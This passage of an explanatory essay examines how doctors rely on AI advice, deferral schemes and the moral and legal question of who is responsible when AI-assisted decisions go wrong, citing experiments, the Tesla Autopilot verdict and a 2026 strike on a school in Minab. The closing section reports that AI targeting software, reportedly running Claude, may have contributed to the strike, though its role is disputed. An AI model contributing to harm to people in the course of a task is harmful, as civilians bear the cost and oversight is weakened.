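The list seems to have misled radiologists the most. When its top diagnosis was wrong, they still gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the explanation with it was correct and 80% if it was not. With the step-by-step format, they followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from considering others.

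The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is less certain. Radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely, between 25% and 31% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%) or a list (65% for the top entry). An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the step-by-step format, but another, restricted to cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant advantage. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the best format reduced the loss but did not remove it.

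### Deciding before seeing the advice

One common remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to think the case through, and they have a reason to pause if the AI disagrees. Raees and Papangelis list this kind of "cognitive forcing" among the methods that improved reliance, along with getting a second opinion on the AI's advice.

Deciding first works mainly by raising t, and it may lower s if people become attached to their first answer. In the worked example, cases where only the program is right are about 2.4 times as common as cases where only the radiologist is right, so each point lost on s cancels about 2.4 points gained on t. Deciding first is a good choice when the person is at least as good as the AI and tends to defer to it, but a doubtful one when the AI is much better and the person already rejects too much good advice. This may be why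 the clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues chose better diagnoses and next steps when the AI went first.

Even then, a hospital could ask its doctors to decide first in a sample of cases. From those cases it would learn its own values of s and t, and therefore whether its doctors trust the software too much or too little.

### Dividing the work in advance

A pair can avoid some disagreements by giving each part of a task to whichever of them does it better. For example, software might measure the size of a bleed while a doctor decides whether the patient is strong enough for surgery. The doctor then doesn't have to choose between two measurements. The few experiments with this kind of division, noted earlier, gave promising but inconclusive results.

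Breaking the AI's work into visible steps isn't enough to recover the lost accuracy. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants checked facts with an AI that laid out its work in several stages. They scored 66% on average, below the AI's 70%. A person who can second-guess the AI at every stage has to make several decisions about whether to trust it, instead of one.

Dividing the work also requires knowing in advance whether the person or the AI is better at each part. That may be possible for a stable task like measuring bleeds, but a new model can make an existing division obsolete.

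### Letting software choose the cases

Another approach is to divide the cases. In "learning to defer", developers train a system to handle the cases it is likely to get right and pass the others to a person. Simpler versions use the AI's confidence to decide which cases to pass on.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested the simpler version at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model was accurate. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and people recruited online were right on 75.1%, or 80.6% when several of them voted.

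The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict unless its confidence was 62% or lower, which left 280 sentences for people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, so accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%. The combination achieved synergy even though the AI was much better than the people overall. People worked only on sentences where they had an advantage, and they did not have to overrule a confident and usually correct AI.

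Accuracy on the 280 sentences rose further, to 91.3%, when people saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources but not its verdict. This evidence helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When they also saw the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

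After practice, people's unaided accuracy on the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing them the evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now lowered their accuracy. Sending them the uncertain sentences still helped. But the researchers picked the cut-off partly because it gave nearly the best result on these sentences, so a hospital that set one in advance should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

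Deferral also requires an AI that can flag its likely errors and a way to check that it does. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets out rules for releasing an AI's answers or sending them to an expert. The rules aim to automate as much work as possible while limiting the error rate among the released answers. The paper also calculates the minimum amount of expert checking needed to guarantee that limit, so experts must keep checking once the system is running.

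In the DeepMind experiment, the AI decided about 85% of the sentences alone, and people decided the rest. By the definitions used here, the AI's share counts as delegation. The experiment is the clearest example here of a pair that beats a stronger AI, but it has a drawback for supporters of a human final say, because it took most of the decisions away from people.

### Learning where the AI fails

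People can also learn to choose better which of the AI's answers to accept. As a simple form of training, Cabrera and colleagues warned some participants about the kinds of item on which the AI did badly, with messages such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The pair scores of 69% and 90% given above appear to come from participants who saw these warnings. Advice without warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task.

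On the birds, the warnings helped with two similar woodpeckers that the AI usually confused. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the warnings removed that loss. On the hotel reviews, participants did no better on the items with warnings, even though the AI's answers had only a 20% chance of being right and there were only two options, so reversing them would have paid off. Participants scored higher overall mainly because they followed the AI more on the other reviews, where it was usually right. Warning people about an AI's weak spots can therefore also lead them to trust it more where it is reliable.

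General knowledge of AI is less reliable protection. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes research on clinical decision software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI overrelied on it more than either novices or experts did. A short course could do harm if it leaves doctors confident about AI in general but ignorant of how their own software fails.

### What skilled users do differently

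The formula assumes that the AI gives one fixed answer, which the person accepts or rejects. In a conversation, the person can question the AI, correct it and get a different answer. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) studied whether some people are better at this than others. It analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others with one of two chatbots, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

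Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, and working with Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

Skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone (a correlation of 0.34). The people who collaborated best tended to write messages that showed thought about what the AI knew and needed to be told. For example, a user might explain which steps they have already tried or supply a fact that the AI seems to have missed. People who did this more were not clearly better at solving problems alone. The same person also tended to get better responses on the questions where they did it more.

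Riedl and Weidmann observed differences between users but did not train anyone, so their results don't prove that teaching people to write such messages would make them better collaborators. A clear, well-specified request may also get a better response whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew. The questions were multiple-choice, and both chatbots are old by the standards of late 2026.

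Even so, the results differ sharply from those for one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), in which people received an AI's answer with an explanation but could not reply. Those pairs achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. The two datasets involve different people and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to conversation. Hospitals still have good reason to compare software that doctors can question with software that only displays a result.

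### Making accuracy count

If people rely too much on AI because checking is a nuisance, giving them a stronger reason to check should help. In research that RAND describes, people were less biased towards automated advice when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

A doctor who has to answer for accuracy gains nothing by following wrong advice. But a manager who asks for a written justification only when a doctor departs from the software makes it easier to agree, as the recruiting director found. That rule would raise s and lower t, even if nobody intended it to. Under a fairer rule, the manager would review a sample of all decisions, including those in which the doctor agreed with the software, and hold the doctor to the same standard in each.

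## Whether a human decision-maker keeps responsibility clear

If a radiologist signs a report that misses a bleed, the patient knows whom to ask about it. People who favor keeping AI in a supporting role see this as one of the main advantages, because the person who decides is responsible. But a signature only shows who had the authority to decide. On most accounts, people are morally responsible for a harm only if they also had control and knowledge. Control means that they could have changed the outcome by acting differently. Knowledge means that they understood what they were doing, or should have, so a radiologist who never read the software's list of known weaknesses can't plead ignorance of them.

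AI advice can weaken both control and knowledge without taking away any of the person's authority.

### Authority without knowledge or control

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes a fighter pilot whose display turns radar and other sensor data into moving icons marked as probable friends or foes. The pilot decides whether to fire, but the software has already interpreted the data, and the pilot has no time to check it. If an icon is wrong, the pilot has freely chosen to attack something that was not there. A radiologist can usually check the software's reading by looking for the bleed on the scan. The knowledge condition is therefore easiest to meet when the person has evidence of their own.

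Designers can weaken a person's control by narrowing the options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants saw six actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

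Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups, and felt that they had known less and had less effect on the outcome. Having two options rather than six made no measurable difference. People with one option could still reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call a choice like this a pseudo-choice.

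The group with one option felt least responsible, but it made the best decisions about protecting the drone and was the only group whose accuracy improved. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all in such cases, and warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices to satisfy a rule. The study's only measure of responsibility was how responsible people felt, and a useless second button might restore that feeling without restoring any control.

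### The responsibility gap

Philosophers first worried about responsibility for machines that act alone. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and a person who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for what happens. If a candle burns down its user's house, the user is at fault, unless the candle exploded, which would be the manufacturer's fault. A machine that keeps learning doesn't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, at great cost to the firm. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had changed since it was installed, and neither could the building's staff. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic,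 or face harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Sparrow applies a similar argument to a weapon that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may not be to blame, since they may have warned the army of the risk, and a system that learns can make choices they never encouraged. The commander who sent the weapon out did not choose the target, so the army can hold the commander responsible only by punishing someone for a decision they did not control. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to bear the blame themselves. Since he thinks a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using these weapons would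 be wrong.

This argument is much weaker when AI only advises, because a person has chosen the action. Matthias considers having an expert verify a machine's cancer diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He rejects the idea only because the machine was meant for remote areas with no expert, whereas a city hospital has experts. But Matthias also says that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them to follow, and an advisory system can have both advantages. Sparrow likewise says that a version of the problem remains when humans have the last word but rely crucially on AI. Using AI as an adviser reduces the risk that nobody will seem responsible, but increases the risk that people will blame the person who decided, even if that person could not have known better.

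### Blame, answers, payment and duty

Whether anything is missing depends on what "responsible" means. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four forms of responsibility, and AI can interfere with each in a different way. After a missed bleed, they raise these questions:

| Form of responsibility | Question after a missed bleed | How AI advice can interfere |
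|---|---|---|
| Culpability, or blame | Did someone do wrong without a good excuse? | The radiologist may have had no reasonable way to spot the software's error |
| Moral accountability | Can the radiologist explain the decision to the patient? | The radiologist may not know why the software rated the scan as normal |
| Public accountability | Can a public hospital justify its use of the software to citizens? | A private supplier may have made the important choices out of public view |
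| Active responsibility | Did people do enough beforehand to prevent such errors? | Each person may assume that someone else is checking |

Liability is a separate question, because the law can make someone pay for a harm without finding them at fault. A hospital might owe compensation even if none of its staff deserve blame.

A person can also owe an explanation without deserving blame. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over and kills a child. Blaming the driver would be unfair, but the driver would be callous to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and none of their concern. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The answer may be short. For example, they could give an assurance that they took every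 precaution and acknowledge their part in what happened.

Kiener's view fits medicine well, although most philosophers who write about answerability reject it because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgment. A patient whose bleed went unnoticed can reasonably expect the radiologist to explain what they looked at and how they used the software, even if any colleague would have missed it too. Keeping a human in charge is therefore more useful for getting patients an explanation than for giving them someone to blame.

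Active responsibility is harder to secure, because relying on AI advice can weaken it. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) describes how this reliance can become a "moral buffer" that psychologically distances people from the results of their actions. A doctor who thinks of a diagnosis as the software's will feel less need to check it. Khomkhunsorn considers this a more pressing problem than having no one to blame.

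### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also disappear because too many people share in a decision. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it arises in any large bureaucracy or company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate it with a car with automated driving. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third provides the machine learning, which draws on data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the driver. After a crash that better decisions could have prevented, each may be able to say truthfully that they could not have foreseen it.

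AI increases the number of people who contribute to a decision and makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that, as a result, victims are less likely to receive compensation and people who can count on having an excuse have less reason to be careful. People who want someone to blame may also settle on a scapegoat.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Like the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, this person absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The person with the final say is the obvious candidate for this role. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, see this risk when designers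 keep a person in the system to cope with unexpected events that the person may be unable to handle.

Naming a human decision-maker can therefore hide the problem of many hands instead of solving it. Suppose a hospital buys software that works poorly on its older scanners, doesn't tell its radiologists, and gives them two minutes per scan. When the software misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, only the radiologist's signature is on the report. An inquiry may examine only the radiologist's decision, although the purchasing department and the managers who set the pace had more power to prevent the error.

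### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees both with those who would halt AI because of the gap and with those who want to bridge it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also argues that autonomous AI does not create such a gap.

Khomkhunsorn combines two arguments for this position, at least with regard to blame. The first is that Matthias requires too much control for responsibility. People rarely have full and direct control over what they set in motion, and partial or indirect control is enough to make them responsible. Someone who sends a self-driving car onto a public road can foresee that it might hit a pedestrian, even if they can't foresee where or when. The second argument is that some harms are nobody's fault. If a pedestrian runs into the road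 in front of a careful driver, nobody deserves blame, and that isn't a gap in morality. The same may be true when a good radiologist and well-tested software both miss a faint bleed.

These arguments work well against the idea that every harm must have a culprit. They are less helpful when several people each made a small mistake, or when one person chose the software and another signed the report. Khomkhunsorn accepts that they also don't address the other forms of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that part of the dispute is an old one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. That may explain why the two sides often seem to talk past each other. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about whom we may fairly resent will find more gaps than someone who thinks it is mainly about who owes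 an explanation.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is that a person can fill the gap by agreeing beforehand to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept for what autonomous military robots do. A radiologist might be said to do something similar by taking a job that includes signing reports prepared with AI.

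An agreement like this can settle who must explain an error, compensate the patient and monitor the software, but not who deserves blame. If a chief physician promises to take the blame for every error, and the software then fails in a way that no reasonable check would have revealed, the promise doesn't make the physician a wrongdoer. Sparrow makes the same point about commanders. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a weapon that picks its own targets adds decisions the officer did not make.

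High standing is an important condition because it gives a person more power over how the system is used. A chief physician can refuse to buy the software, hire more radiologists or switch the system off. A junior radiologist who must use the software to keep their job can do none of these things, so their acceptance of responsibility means much less. Hospitals that want someone to take responsibility in advance should choose a person with enough power to prevent the harm.

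### Tracing responsibility to earlier choices

People can be responsible for harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. Khomkhunsorn gives the example of a drunk driver who has lost control of the car by the time it hits someone. The driver is still to blame for choosing to drink and then drive, but would not be if someone had secretly drugged their drink. With AI, someone else may have made the earlier choice. If the radiologist had no fair chance of catching the software's error, responsibility may lie with the developer who tested it carelessly or the manager who allowed two minutes per scan.

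This idea is part of what philosophers mean by "meaningful human control", a phrase that became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

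Giving a human the final say does not guarantee that either condition is met. A radiologist who signs reports without knowing where the software fails does not satisfy the tracing condition, although a well-informed manager might. The condition is most useful before anything goes wrong, because a hospital can check who on its staff understands the software well enough to answer for it, and train someone if no one does.

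After a harm, tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision works best when that decision was clearly careless. It works less well when the developers disclosed the weakness, the hospital had good reasons to accept it and the radiologist followed the instructions. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose sharing responsibility as a solution for medical AI that nobody can fully explain. That seems right, provided each person's share comes with a specific duty, because otherwise sharing brings back the problem of many hands.

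### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to put a number on how much the person contributes. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, a person's actual influence on what happens. Their measure of the second is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's output:

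human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum covers each possible action z, and p(z) is the probability of that action. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the action after we learn the machine's output. A share of 0 means that the output determines the action, and a share of 1 means that the output gives no information about the action.

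Suppose a program labels half of a set of scans "bleed" and the other half "no bleed", and a radiologist follows it 80% of the time, whichever label it gives. The two possible final reports are then equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Once we know the program's label, the remaining uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits, where 0.32 and 2.32 are −log₂ of 0.8 and 0.2. The radiologist's share is therefore about 0.72. If they follow the program 95% of the time, the share falls to about 0.29, and at 99% it is about 0.08.

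Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon system in which a person can always override the machine. They assumed the person is rational, knows how good the machine is, has separate information about the target and cares about the same outcomes as the designers. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share fell below 20%. The share was the same whether the machine waited for approval or went ahead unless the person stopped it. But the model ignores time, and a busy operator may well miss the chance to stop the machine. The share rose when the person and the designers disagreed strongly about how bad each kind of error would be, because the person had a reason to go against the machine's advice.

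People seem to behave and feel roughly as the model predicts. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) report two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly with participants' actual shares and with how responsible they felt. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They followed it less than they should have, and so took on a larger share than was optimal.

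### Why a small share can carry full responsibility

The measure is a useful warning that a human in the loop does not necessarily make a difference. But it shows only how well the machine's output predicts the action, whatever the reason, so a share of 0.08 does not mean 8% of the blame. A radiologist who studies every scan and agrees with an excellent program 99% of the time has the same share as one who signs 99% of its answers without looking. Someone who ignores the program and tosses a coin has a share of 1.

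A radiologist who checks a program's readings may have little influence on average, but their job is to catch the rare scans that the program gets wrong, and on those scans the decision is theirs. Similarly, a lifeguard makes no difference on most days because nobody is drowning, but that does not excuse being asleep on the day somebody is. Low average influence reduces the radiologist's blame only if it is low because they had no real chance of recognising the errors.

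An average also can't settle a dispute about one event. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, discuss the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and the chief executive resigned. Whether that was fair depends partly on how many false alarms the systems produced and what else people knew at the time. Douer and Meyer therefore propose two further measures. One compares the person's final beliefs with what they would have believed from the machine's information alone and from their own information alone. The other asks how reasonable the person's action was, by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best available action:

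reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

Here U is the expected benefit given what the person knew, and e is about 2.72. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores about 0.37. This is closer to how people judge fault, because it compares the action with what a sensible person would have done with the same information. But the score depends on the units. Measuring the same benefits on a scale with numbers ten times as large would reduce the 0.37 to almost zero. The score may help to compare decisions judged on the same scale, but a court could not treat it as a degree of guilt.

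### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, start from a different question. They ask whether a choice made a bad outcome more likely than an alternative would have, and what each party could be expected to know. Their measure of blameworthiness compares an arrangement a with an alternative a′:

blameworthiness = max{0, P(bad outcome | a) − P(bad outcome | a′)}

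If a hospital's radiologists miss 2 bleeds per 1,000 scans when working alone and 3 per 1,000 under a new arrangement with software, the new arrangement's blameworthiness is 0.001. The account then reduces this figure if the arrangement saves money or effort.

Qi and colleagues study an arrangement in which the AI decides when it is confident and otherwise flags the case for a person. To judge an error, they ask whether people working without AI would also have made it. If not, the error was avoidable, and responsibility falls on the AI and on whoever designed the rule for flagging cases. If people would have made the same error, responsibility falls on the human if the AI flagged the case. If the AI did not flag it, responsibility stays with the AI and the designer, even though flagging the case would not have changed the result. They justify this on the grounds that the system should have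 considered asking for help.

The two accounts can therefore disagree sharply. A radiologist who almost always follows the software has a tiny share of the responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure, but may bear all of it for a flagged case on the account of Qi and colleagues. Their focus on what people should have known is the better guide to moral responsibility, but some of their verdicts are hard to accept. An AI can't owe anyone an apology or compensation, so its part of the responsibility has to fall on people. It also seems harsh to hold a radiologist responsible for an error they would have made even without the software, unless they were careless.

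When a person decides every case, the same approach would start with what each party had reason to know. The developer should know which scanners the software has been tested on, and the hospital should know which scanners it owns. A radiologist who has been told that the software often misses bleeds on the older machines should check those scans more carefully. If nobody passed the warning on, the hospital bears more responsibility than the radiologist who signed the report.

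## How people, courts and professions assign blame

People who assign blame for a real error usually have fewer facts than a philosopher's example provides. A jury may have little more than a signed report and the testimony of people with something to lose. Experiments suggest that people with such limited information put more of the blame on someone who worked with an AI than on someone who worked with a colleague. Courts and professions are still working out how much responsibility that person should bear.

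### Sharing blame with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had caused the mistake. Participants then divided the responsibility using a slider from 0 to 100. A higher number meant more responsibility for the person or, in the all-human team, for one particular member.

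| The team's mistake | Who is judged | Score when paired with AI | Score when paired with a person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against applicants | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified financial details | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients could not afford | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
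| Discrimination, second experiment | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination, second experiment | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d measures the difference in standard deviations, like the g described earlier, but without the correction for small samples. The person's share rose by 7 to 13 points when the teammate was an AI. It rose even when participants judged themselves, although people usually prefer to shift blame elsewhere. The rise was about as large for a trivial filing error as for falsified finances.

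Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people see an AI as carrying out instructions within limits that others have set, and so hold the human responsible as the one who could have questioned the result or acted differently. In the second experiment, participants rated the person as much more autonomous than the AI, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the extra responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings to fit their earlier judgment. The researchers also tested two other explanations, that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and that people think an AI has no mind, but neither explained the effect.

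The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and the first experiment's result is barely statistically significant. Participants disagreed much more about the human-AI teams than about the all-human ones, so the averages hide some people who blamed the AI heavily. Every story was about an imaginary bank and presented the work as joint. A radiologist with explicit authority to reject the software's advice might well get more blame than these figures suggest.

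An earlier set of experiments, published in 2023 as *Intelligence brings responsibility*, seems to point the other way. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy asked people about a driver who had help from a warning system. People held an AI-powered system partly responsible for what happened, along with the driver. They did not hold a purely mechanical system responsible, even though they described both systems as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

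The two results are compatible because Longin and colleagues compared an AI with a simpler device, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague. Together, the results suggest that people assign little or no responsibility to a mechanical tool, some to an AI and more to a person. In the last three bank experiments, participants still assigned the AI between about 35% and 44% of the responsibility.

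Someone injured by the mistake can't collect that share from the AI. A court has to assign it to the user, the employer or the company that made the system, or leave the injured person without it.

### Mock jurors and the missed bleed

For a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some versions involved no AI, some had an AI that also missed the problem, and some had an AI that flagged it. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, it reports 78.7% and 63.5%.

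The difference isn't necessarily unfair, even though the radiologist missed the same thing in both versions. A flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and ignoring a warning is usually worse than never having had one. It would be unfair if participants assumed that the radiologist had ignored the flag, when a careful doctor might have examined the spot and judged it harmless.

According to the podcast Code & Cure's summary of the study, physicians seem to gain little protection when the AI misses the same finding they do. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

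Radiologists faced a version of this problem before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think something was obvious once we know the answer. The bias may be stronger when an AI program has marked the abnormality, because the plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury an arrow that was on the screen before the radiologist signed the report.

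The researchers also told some participants how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that these participants were less harsh on radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms (a false discovery rate of 50%) lowered the share who held the radiologist liable from 72.9% to 48.8%, about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed.

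That is a large effect, but the reasoning behind it may be poor. If one scan in 50 shows a bleed and half of the flags are correct, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 2% to 50%, which is a strong reason for the radiologist to look again. Participants may have taken the 50% to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss. The figure is a good reason to forgive a radiologist for dismissing a flag only if the radiologist looked carefully first.

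Disclosure could also hurt the doctor. A jury that learned 95% of the flags were correct would probably be harsher on a doctor who had dismissed one. As the software improves, overriding it will become harder to defend in court, even in the unusual cases where the doctor had good grounds.

All of these participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts. A difference of 23 points could still matter, even in the many claims that settle before trial, because lawyers settle partly by guessing what a jury would do.

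### What overriding the software costs the doctor

Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 flags, 97 of them correctly. Those 97 patients avoid unnecessary further scans or treatment, and most never learn about the flag. The other three had bleeds, and their lawyers can show that the software flagged the bleeds. A colleague who accepted all 100 flags would have caused many needless tests but face much less risk of a lawsuit.

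Blame therefore gives doctors a reason to agree with the software's false alarms, which they are supposed to catch. This encourages overreliance even among doctors who can tell correct flags from false ones.

Following unusual advice isn't always legally safe either, as the malpractice insurer Richard Anderson warned. A doctor can lose a case for rejecting a correct flag on a scan or for accepting a wrong suggestion about treatment. The doctor's safest course legally is to accept flags that lead only to another test and reject suggestions that depart from ordinary practice. Patients may do worse under that policy than under the doctor's honest judgment.

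The same research team has tested one way to reduce the pressure. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read a scan only once, after the AI had flagged a bleed, and missed it. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan twice. The missed bleed and the final report were the same in both versions. According to Penn State, the team used the same hypothetical case as in its earlier study.

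Reading a scan twice fits the earlier suggestion that doctors should sometimes commit to an answer before they see the AI's. It gives them a record of independent thought and apparently some legal protection. But a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether reading twice would also help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality. A hospital could limit second readings to flags that the radiologist wants to dismiss, which would take much less time than reading every scan twice.

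### A driver, a car company and a jury

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. Its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

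In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided the resulting case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, and put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed its third, about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not on trial.

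Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much. In early 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said it would appeal, and an appeals court could still reduce or overturn the award.

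The jury's split fits the bank experiments quite well. The jury put most of the fault on the human and assigned the system's substantial share to the company behind it. Tesla bore a third of the fault but owed about three quarters of the damages the jury set, because only Tesla had to pay punitive damages. A company that keeps a human nominally in charge may still have to pay for how it designed and described the system.

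The verdict is only a rough guide to what would happen with medical software. Autopilot goes beyond a supporting role because it steers and brakes unless the driver steps in, while a radiologist's program waits for the radiologist to write the report. A jury might therefore blame the program's maker less. But the plaintiffs' argument would apply to any firm that tells users to stay alert while selling a product that makes it easy to stop paying attention.

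### The strike on Minab

In war, the public may not learn whether AI contributed to an error. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's November article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that the US military used Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

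Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Palantir said there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

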